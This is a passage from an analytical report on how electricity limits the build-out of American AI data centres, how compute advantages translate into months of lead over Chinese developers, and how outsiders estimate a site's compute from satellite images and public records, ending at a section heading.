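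On-site plants still need permits and fuel. For two months in the autumn of 2026, Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centres. It resumed in November and approved about 5 GW within a week, bringing the state's total to about 26 GW, according to the energy research firm Cleanview's newsletter (Thomas, 2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised during her campaign to pause all data-centre permits until the state adopted new safeguards.

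Phillips-Robins and colleagues regard on-site power as a temporary source for data centres until they can connect to the grid. It costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power and is harder to run reliably at gigawatt scale. They still think it has been essential, and that without it American construction times would be closer to Germany's, which are about 18 months longer. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about on-site power at large sites, and notes that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid.

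### How much extra to pay for speed

In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) compared ways to power a training site with 100,000 H100s at 4,317 places across the continental United States. The site would need up to about 131 MW, including cooling. For each place, they estimated hourly demand from the local climate and designed the cheapest off-grid systems that would meet it at least 99% of the time.

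The options were a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two off-grid systems of solar panels and batteries. One of the solar designs converts its output to alternating current, which the grid uses. The other keeps it as direct current, which chips use, and costs 18% less on average because it needs no inverters and wastes less energy.

The researchers assumed that solar takes two years to build, gas about four because of the wait for turbines, and a grid connection two and a half to five depending on the region. They then added the value of the computing that a developer loses while it waits:

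speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (cost of the power supply + rental value of the idle chips) ÷ electricity delivered

Both halves of the fraction discount later years at 7% a year. At the market rent of $2.40 an hour for an H100, leaving 100,000 of them idle for a year costs:

100,000 × $2.40 × 8,760 hours ≈ $2.1 billion

The direct-current solar system would supply electricity in West Texas at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. For a site that draws 100 MW on average, the difference is about $190 million a year. Waiting a year for grid power costs as much as paying that difference for 11 years.

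When the cost of idle chips was included, direct-current solar was the cheapest option in 85% of places and the grid was cheapest in the other 15%. If developers could build gas plants in three years, solar would be cheapest in 55% of places, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

These percentages depend heavily on valuing a chip-hour at $2.40. Newkirk and colleagues count the full rent of every chip as lost while the site waits for power. In Carnegie's model, a 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month, but a year's delay costs only $543 million, because most of the revenue is postponed rather than lost and developers usually don't take delivery of the chips until the building is nearly finished. Scaled up to 131 MW, Carnegie's figure is about 80 cents per chip-hour. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that solar beats the grid at the median location only if a chip-hour is worth at least $1.61.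 At Carnegie's value, the grid would be the better choice in more than half of the country.

The model also leaves out piston engines and fuel cells, which many developers are buying. It assumes that land is easy to get and that suppliers can provide direct-current equipment at a scale nobody has tried. Land would be a serious problem for a larger site. Epoch estimates that each gigawatt of panels needs 30 square kilometres. A data centre drawing a steady gigawatt would need four or five gigawatts of panels, which would take up more than twice the area of Manhattan. The study is stronger evidence that developers should pay extra for speed than that they should use solar to get it.

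### Progress at the Stargate sites

Stargate is a $500 billion programme to build data centres for OpenAI, and its progress gives a direct test of how fast power arrives. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven American sites in April, with a total planned capacity of over 9 GW by 2029:

| Site | Planned capacity, including cooling | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and the grid |
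| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | New generation and storage, mostly built by the developer |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 70% solar, wind and batteries |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | The local utility, with batteries |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Probably the grid |

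Only Abilene was running then, at about 0.3 GW. Epoch had first estimated 0.6 GW, but halved that after Oracle published a lower figure. By November the site had reached about 1.15 GW, close to its full planned size. Epoch had forecast in 2025 that the site would pass 1 GW in July 2026, so it reached that level at most four months late.

In the same forecast, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW in January, and it had done so by March. Meta's Prometheus site was due to pass 1 GW in May. But in November, no site outside the top three had more than 824 MW of IT power, which is just under 1 GW with cooling at Epoch's usual ratio for big cloud companies. Prometheus was therefore probably at least six months late. These estimates don't show how much of the delay came from power rather than chips or construction.

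The newer Stargate sites have had clearer trouble with power. In Shackelford County, the original permit for 709 MW of gas engines covered less than half of what the campus needed. Thomas reports that the state approved 620 engines, totalling 2,582 MW, on 19 November, after its two-month pause. The developer had promised the first building for late 2026, so the engines may arrive after it is ready.

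In New Mexico the pipeline is officially delayed by just under six months, but ServerNews reported in July that SemiAnalysis thinks gas problems could hold up the site for a year or two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), updated in September, still forecast 5.1 million H100 equivalents there at the end of 2028, slightly more than it had forecast in April. The Wisconsin site may miss its planned opening in the second half of 2027 because regulators haven't approved the power lines, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026).

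None of this has reduced OpenAI's ambitions much. In August it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), which would be about as large as the seven original sites together. Having many sites protects OpenAI from a long delay at any one of them, at least for work that doesn't have to run in one place.

### Building in power-rich partner countries

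American companies can also build where other governments offer power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used a model to estimate how long a large data centre takes to go from approval to first operation in ten countries. The United Arab Emirates was fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Britain took 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. These estimates exclude the time needed to obtain the main permits and a source of power, which can be among the longest delays. The American figure also assumes a favourable state such as Texas.

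Building data centres abroad therefore saves little time at present. Its main benefit is extra capacity if American sites run short of power or voters block them. With another year of delay, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the model's ranking of returns to developers, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada.

The Gulf states are the obvious partners because they have energy and money, and their governments can order utilities to put AI first. But they generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of 91 GW, so 10 GW of data centres would use more than a tenth of it. The Gulf states are also within range of Iranian drones. If war delayed construction by a year and raised insurance and shipping costs, returns in the UAE would be 7.8% below those in the United States, according to the model.

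Building abroad also means giving up some control. A host government can tax and inspect a data centre, require its owner to work with local partners, and influence the safety rules for models trained there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a group of hosts could gain leverage like that of the oil exporters in OPEC, because losing even a small share of the world's compute would be damaging. Hosts would still rely on foreign companies for chips and updated models, so those companies would have leverage over them too.

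The Carnegie paper recommends that the United States rely mainly on democratic allies, partly because of the Gulf governments' ties to China. CNAS (2025) similarly warned that non-democratic countries with plenty of energy were trying to attract frontier-scale data centres. Together with India and the United States, the allies generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, but many of them are slow to connect new sites. A cluster in Germany would be politically safer than one in Abu Dhabi but would take nearly twice as long to open.

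### How long the delay is likely to be

A reasonable estimate is that power problems will delay each of the largest American sites due by 2028 by three to twelve months. New Carlisle was at most two months behind Epoch's forecast and Abilene at most four, while Prometheus was probably at least six months behind. Construction times suggest a similar upper limit. Abilene's first buildings took 13 to 16 months, compared with Carnegie's American average of 24, so the typical project takes eight to eleven months longer than one of the fastest, though some of that difference is unrelated to electricity.

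A single site can lose much more time, plausibly one or two years where everything depends on one pipeline or power line, as in New Mexico. A developer that simply waits for the grid in Northern Virginia could lose more than that. CSIS was right about how long the grid takes, but the leading companies have mostly stopped waiting for it, which is why Epoch was right about them.

The range assumes that on-site power keeps up with demand. A six-month delay to every project would set the build-out back six months, but it could still grow at the same rate. If manufacturers or regulators limit how much capacity developers can add each year, the delay gets longer every year. SemiAnalysis expects data centres to need more than 50 GW of on-site equipment a year by 2029, about twice what Texas has permitted so far. A long freeze on permits in Texas could also push the national delay past a year, because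 three of the seven Stargate sites are there and few other states approve on-site gas as readily.

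## How many months of lead extra computing power buys

When a cluster opens six months late, its owner's models fall behind by less than six months, because researchers keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. Estimating how far behind the models fall, or how many months of lead a large advantage in chips provides, requires a way to convert a ratio of compute into time.

### From a compute ratio to months

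A lead in months is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability that the leader has already reached. Suppose that capability depends only on training compute, that the leader has *R* times as much of it, and that the follower's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the follower has *g*ᵗ times what it started with, so it reaches the leader's original level when *g*ᵗ = *R*. In months, this gives:

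lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows fourfold a year, as it did for frontier training runs before 2025, a tenfold advantage is worth about 20 months:

12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 20

Better algorithms help the follower catch up sooner. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of capability sixfold each year, then effective compute, which counts those gains as if they were extra hardware, grows 24-fold a year (4 × 6). The same tenfold advantage is then worth about 9 months, and a doubling about 2.6:

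12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(24) ≈ 8.7

12 × ln(2) ÷ ln(24) ≈ 2.6

Each further doubling adds 2.6 months but takes twice as many chips as the one before. A leader whose computing advantage falls from ninefold to threefold therefore loses only half of its lead in months.

The most important assumption is that both sides have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the follower's algorithms were six months behind, the leader's advantage in effective compute would be 2.4 times larger (the square root of six), and its lead would be about 3.4 months longer. The formula also assumes that both sides put the same share of their compute into their best model, and that the follower's compute keeps growing. Without new chips, a follower with a ninefold compute deficit would need about 15 months instead of 8 to reach the leader's present level through better algorithms.

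### Current estimates of the inputs

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place all the models on one scale of capability. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within three Llama families, each trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They credited the frontier progress that compute didn't explain to algorithms.

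The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. Each of the three model families studied had only four models, and the Llama 3.1 family gave a much higher figure than the other two. The central estimate rises to ninefold when it is based on the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

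Growth in compute is also uncertain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, slower than the fourfold growth in training runs. For a doubling and for the American advantage of seven or nine to one, the formula gives:

| Yearly growth assumed | Twofold advantage | Sevenfold advantage | Ninefold advantage |
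|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4×, algorithms unchanged | 6 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| Compute 2.5×, algorithms 6× | 3.1 months | 8.6 months | 9.7 months |
| Compute 4×, algorithms 6× | 2.6 months | 7.3 months | 8.3 months |
| Compute 4×, algorithms 9× | 2.3 months | 6.5 months | 7.4 months |
| Compute 4×, algorithms 50× | 1.6 months | 4.4 months | 5.0 months |

The true uncertainty is probably smaller than the gap between the top and bottom rows, because the lead can be calculated without estimating algorithmic progress separately. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and ten times as much compute raised a model by about 0.39 units. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a lead of 8.4 months for a tenfold compute advantage. Using the highest and lowest values for each input gives a range of 5 to 12 months. The estimate still relies on old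 Llama models, and Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether algorithmic progress is equally fast at every scale of compute.

Leads also get shorter when progress speeds up, because the follower closes the same capability gap sooner. In the same data, the frontier moved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. At the faster rate, a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of less than seven months. A six-month lead in 2026 may therefore represent a bigger capability gap than one in 2023.

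### How far behind Chinese models are

Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This works as a rough comparison of the two countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a public closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model with that score becoming available. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release, and the earlier Kimi K3 had been 95.

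The same Kimi model is much further behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to newer data. A commenter replying to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that an OpenAI model had first passed Kimi's score on 23 April, exactly six months before Moonshot released Kimi. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap between open and closed models on that index at about four months. Mozilla got a similar figure from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

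Two estimates cover only hacking skills. Barry examined GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The other estimate is in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. Dan Wang's estimate, published by Freedom Frequency, compares the two countries' leading developers rather than open and closed models.

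| What the estimate compares | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, 4 November | 2 months | Raschka |
| The same model on 3 December | 3 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on Epoch's index, at release | 6 months | Reply to Abu Baker |
| Open and closed models on Epoch's index, average | 4 months | Mozilla |
| Open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
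| Open and closed models, hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| American and Chinese developers | 6–9 months | Freedom Frequency |

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. A follower falls another day behind every day until it releases a better model, which is why Kimi went from two months behind to three without either side's models changing. The choice of tests also matters, because a model can be close to the frontier at ordinary coding and much further behind at hacking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed.

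Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was six months behind by Raschka's measure, twice as far behind as China's Kimi. So the lag of open-weight models partly reflects which companies choose to publish their weights, and not only which country they are in.

All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that include three internal models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so it's hard to know how much to add to the lag.

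An American lead of four to seven months is a reasonable reading of the public evidence, with Wang's figure more plausible if the Americans are holding back more than the Chinese. The formula gives seven to ten months for the national ratios at the growth rates in the second and third rows of its table. The gap between the companies that train the models is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which converts to about five months. The close match with the public evidence may be partly luck, because the followers' worse algorithms would lengthen the lag while copying shortens it.

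### How followers shorten the lag

One way to copy a stronger model is distillation, in which a developer sends that model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The answers are worked examples of abilities that the leader had to develop through long and expensive training. Wang thinks distillation has helped Chinese engineers stay close behind American labs. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress, because the compute for a distilled model's final training run doesn't include the compute used to develop the stronger model.

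Ideas spread even without distillation. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes algorithmic secrets as leaky. Developers learn a lot from talking to a rival's model, reading its documentation and hiring the rival's researchers, both within and between countries. This is the best reason to accept, at least as an approximation, the formula's assumption that rivals have equally good algorithms.

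Theft of a model's weights would shorten the lag much more suddenly. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese developers are about six months behind in mid-2026, and two months behind after they steal an American model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can remove most of it overnight by theft or distillation, and thinks American labs are not on track to protect themselves from a determined government.

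Efficient design has the same effect as extra chips. A follower that gets three times as much out of each operation cuts a ninefold deficit to a threefold one and halves its lag. But the leader can copy the improvement, so the benefit may not last. China's best-known example, DeepSeek's R1, is also less dramatic than early reports of a $6 million training budget suggested. The AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the real cost at around $1.6 billion, much of it spent on chips bought before export controls stopped the sales.

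Copying doesn't help a follower get ahead, and it makes the follower depend on the leader's progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that if American companies slowed down, China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

### Whether power limits single runs or total use

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave an unusually detailed account, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), of how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders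 generally overestimate how much compute the company uses for training. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The gigawatt site from the earlier example could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days. Spread over 100 days, a run of that size would need about 42 MW of IT power. Chinese sites that could complete such a run include the Zhengzhou cluster and Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei. Epoch AI lists the Zhangbei campus at about 130,000 H100e, enough to finish the run in about three weeks.

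Some models may be much larger. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's biggest models took more than 10²⁶ operations, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5, and that its next one will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Training that next model would still occupy the gigawatt site for only about two months. Electricity therefore limits the total computing a developer can do, including the experiments that produce better algorithms, rather than single training runs of the present size.

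Experiments could easily take up most of a developer's compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of the audited disclosure they want companies to publish, in which a company uses 64% of its compute for research to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. These figures are illustrative. Real ones are scarce, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track.

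Models can also improve without bigger or better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages teach it to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had equal perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Newer models still scored higher on Epoch's index, and their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35–75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models. If it does, about half of recent progress would have been possible without any improvement in pretraining.

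This gives a rough estimate of how much lead would be lost to delays in getting power. If electricity sets the whole American build-out back by three to twelve months, the likely range for the largest sites, and compute grows 2.5 times a year, American developers would have 80% to 40% of the compute they would otherwise have had. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, that loss is equivalent to one to four months of lead. That is a lot when the lead is only four to seven months, but it probably wouldn't put China ahead by itself.

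A complete halt in American compute growth would take much longer to erase the advantage in chips. If Chinese compute went on growing 2.5 times a year, China would need about two years and five months to close a ninefold gap. For electricity to put China ahead around 2030, American growth would therefore have to slow sharply for years, and China would also have to get the chips.

### Compute as research labour

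Parrack argues, in work published by the research group Forethought in October 2026, that the American advantage in compute will matter more as AI takes over AI research. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company with more chips can run more of them, and more experiments at the same time. On this view, the multiyear American lead in compute matters more than the few months' lead of American models.

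Adding researchers speeds up research less than proportionally, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI, so speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. At 1.9 times the speed, the leading lab would do nearly 23 months of its rival's research in a year, so if nothing leaked, its lead would grow by almost 11 months every year.

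The lead hasn't grown like that so far, so Parrack's argument is mainly a forecast. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, even though Wang thinks the gap in compute has kept widening. Leaks could explain this, but AI may also not be doing enough of the research yet to widen the lead. According to the online essay *My picture of the present in AI*, AI tools that make engineering 1.6 times as fast speed up overall AI progress by only 15–20%. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of researchers' work, experiments still need compute, and new algorithms account for only perhaps 60–80% of progress.

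The argument has a second part, which doesn't depend on faster research. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them, as workers in the economy or for defence. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research, an American lab could match that and the country would still have 17 times as much left over for other uses. The figure of 17 assumes that only one lab does the matching:

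(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

If five labs each did so, the ratio would fall to 13, which is still very large.

Parrack argues from this that the United States has room to "pace" its AI research, or run it deliberately below full speed while it improves safety and security. He thinks it might lose little or no time by doing so. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, which is comparable to the lead the formula gives for a doubling of compute.

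Pacing looks more damaging to the lead on Larsen and Dean's figures. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. If only American companies accepted that limit and China continued at its usual speed, a year's delay would be longer than the entire present lead. China probably wouldn't keep its usual speed, for the reason Lifland and colleagues give, but the risk of losing the lead is a good reason for Washington to choose a milder limit or seek one that covers both countries.

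Parrack considers three objections: that China could pool its compute, that export controls could fail, and that the United States could accidentally lose its lead while pacing. Failed controls would weaken the argument but not destroy it. If the national compute advantage fell from 9:1 to 3:1, the square-root rule would give the United States research 1.7 times as fast as China's instead of 3 times. Accidentally losing the lead is a more serious danger, because these estimates hold only if both countries have equally capable AI. A rival with better AI researchers could make up for having fewer of them.

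### What China could gain by pooling its compute

The AI Futures Project has worked through the first of these objections in more detail. It starts from the estimate that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. Among companies, Google had about 15%, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the group's scenario, the Chinese government gathers two-thirds of the country's chips, or 10% of the world total, into one national project, while the leading American company's share grows to 15–20%.

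The American leader would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, even though the United States as a whole had five times as much as China. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, this is a lead of 1.5 to 2.6 months. The scenario puts China three to six months behind, so the group must expect the United States to have other advantages.

China's share of the world's AI compute now looks smaller. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of this compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If China pooled two-thirds of its share in a national project, the leading American developer would have 2.2 to 3 times as much compute, which would give it a lead of about three to four months. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would reduce the gap if their owners let the project use them.

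Pooling would take a single Chinese developer from 1% of the world's compute to 10%, a tenfold increase worth almost nine months by the formula. But China could do this only once. Afterwards the project could grow only as fast as the country's chip supply, and all other Chinese companies would have to share a third of the compute they had before. A national project would also have to combine different kinds of chips in different places. In November 2026 Wang was still describing separate Chinese labs scrambling for chips, so pooling on this scale doesn't seem to have begun.

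The AI Futures Project also considers whether China could compensate with talent, since it graduates twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States. The group doubts that China has better researchers overall, because the United States recruits from the whole world. It adds that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a research workforce 1,000 times as large, with AI systems as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times faster. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese talent advantage "barely even registers".

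That conclusion seems too strong. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and if each speeds up progress by the same proportion, a 25-fold gain works out to about 38% for one doubling and 90% for two. Extra people would add less, because part of the 25-fold gain comes from the quality of the AI researchers. But a 90% gain would match the one Parrack expects the leading American lab to get from having 3.5 times as much compute.

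## What outsiders can learn about a data centre from satellites and public records

Companies rarely publish the compute figures needed to estimate who leads in AI and by how much, so outsiders work them out from satellite images, permits and sales records. Governments would need similar evidence to decide whether a rival's project was worth sabotaging, or whether a country was keeping to an agreement on AI.

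### Why a large cluster is hard to hide

Satellite images can show a giant data centre while it is being built, before it has any chips. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show a car, but they show cleared land and new roofs. Sharper commercial images show the equipment. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

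Public documents also contain details about data centres. In the United States, builders normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes the site's blueprints and owner. Contractors advertise their work, and grid operators report large new customers. Researchers, air-conditioning technicians, hardware vendors and many others also know about the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would have inspectors interview some of these people.

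Researchers can often find a data centre in satellite images from a small hint about its location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched the county on Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centres without such a hint, because the buildings can look like any other industrial site.

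Some of the clues are becoming less useful. The largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they would need to run at full load, and some have none. In China, substations are often inside buildings, where satellites can't see them. But outsiders can count the turbines at a site that generates its own power.

### Measuring Huawei's campus at Horinger

The estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus has about 81,000 H100e began with a count of cooling units. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images of all three zones and first ruled out the North zone. In August 2026 one building there had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling. Buildings in the South zone had many more units. AI servers need far more cooling than the North buildings have, so those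 buildings are unlikely to contain many. The North buildings' cooling hadn't changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that builders were still installing it.

That left four buildings. Since chips turn their power into heat, the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much they can draw:

IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch estimates how much heat each cooling unit removes with a model based on specifications for hundreds of products. The model uses the unit's type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, the model gave 210.5 MW for seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

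The four Horinger buildings came to 286 MW. Epoch AI multiplied this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development area, to get about 216 MW. Excluding one building that was not yet running reduced the estimate to 170 MW.

The images also showed when each building started up. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured "ghosts" in the picture. The first building was structurally complete in February 2025, and its fans were turning in an image from June. In March 2026 water vapour seemed to be rising from its towers. A second building still had a crane over it that month, but by 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch can date its start to within about ten weeks. For the building that isn't running yet, the researchers estimated a start date from a September local government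 notice, allowing three more months for installing servers.

The last step was to estimate the number of chips. Sales records show that the Huawei chips available about four months before each building opened were mostly Ascend 910Cs. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including other equipment, 170 MW supports about 113,000 chips. This count is derived from the power estimate, so neither can be used to check the other. Cottier and Bye did find the count plausible, since it would mean Horinger took about 11% of all 910Cs sold.

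### Where the wide error range comes from

The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, and errors in the cooling model could account for much of that range. Product specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI found smaller errors where it had another estimate to compare with. The model gave between 77% and 118% of the other figure, though Epoch had tuned the model on the same comparisons.

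Epoch's 80% range for power estimates is a factor of 1.4 either way. The 90% range would be a factor of about 1.54 if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For Horinger, the uncertainty about power alone gives a range of 53,000 to 125,000 H100e. The rest of the published range presumably reflects doubts about which chips Huawei installed and how full the racks are, since the 76% figure doesn't come from Huawei's buildings.

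Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch's researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The cooling model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Estimates are better when several kinds of evidence agree. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch used six kinds, including substations, turbines and company reports, which gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch settled on 147 MW. It still overestimated how much of Abilene was running, because installed equipment is much easier to measure than equipment in use.

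### How much compute the surveys miss

Epoch's directory covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Epoch calculates this share by comparing the compute at its listed sites with the total that chipmakers have sold. A year earlier, the directory covered about 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

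Epoch's directory probably misses little compute at sites as large as New Carlisle. It concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also misses many sites under 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute. Most of the sites it lists are American, so its coverage is weakest for China, the country whose progress Washington most wants to measure.

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities run by over 60 operators and used the map to estimate China's capacity at 24 GW. It also found about 20 GW of scheduled capacity and another 30 GW announced. Everlyn and colleagues give three reasons why earlier estimates had differed fifteenfold. ByteDance, the biggest tenant, is a private company that doesn't file annual reports with American regulators, several of the largest landlords are also unlisted, and most of the records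 are in Chinese.

The map is much better evidence about buildings than about AI, because it includes data centres of all kinds. SemiAnalysis also sells the detailed data, so outsiders can't easily check it. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the capacity and rents nearly all of its share, so outsiders can't identify the tenant from a photograph of the building. Even the ranking of China's largest AI sites is unsettled. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye named only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but Epoch's own directory puts a third, Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, well ahead of Horinger.

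Chip sales provide another way to look for missing compute. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used Epoch's data to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one place, they would nearly match Colossus 2. They are almost certainly scattered, but the figure gives a rough upper limit on the largest cluster that could be hidden. Tracing a chip to its owner, however, doesn't show where it is.

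### What images can and can't settle

Satellite images are useful for checking companies' claims about construction. On 21 April 2025, Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April showed that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in late August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company had also moved its target date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, and the later date fits the images better.

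xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra ones after residents complained. A satellite image from October showed 12.

Images of an unfinished building can reveal how its racks will be laid out, but once the roof is on, outsiders can't see which chips are inside. Cooling may still help identify AI data centres, since it distinguished Horinger's zones when the buildings looked the same. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought satellites were unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, which now looks too pessimistic for the largest sites. The contracts that show which AI developer rents a site are often secret, and no image shows whether its chips are training a new model or answering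 customers' questions.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) showed that a power meter at the site, outside the chips, can often detect training that an operator has disguised as inference. The most successful disguise still escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. A foreign government can't install such a meter without the owner's consent.

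Satellite images and public records don't show how good the resulting model is. A developer whose algorithms are a year ahead could have about six times the effective compute of a rival with an identical building.

### How small or well hidden a site must be

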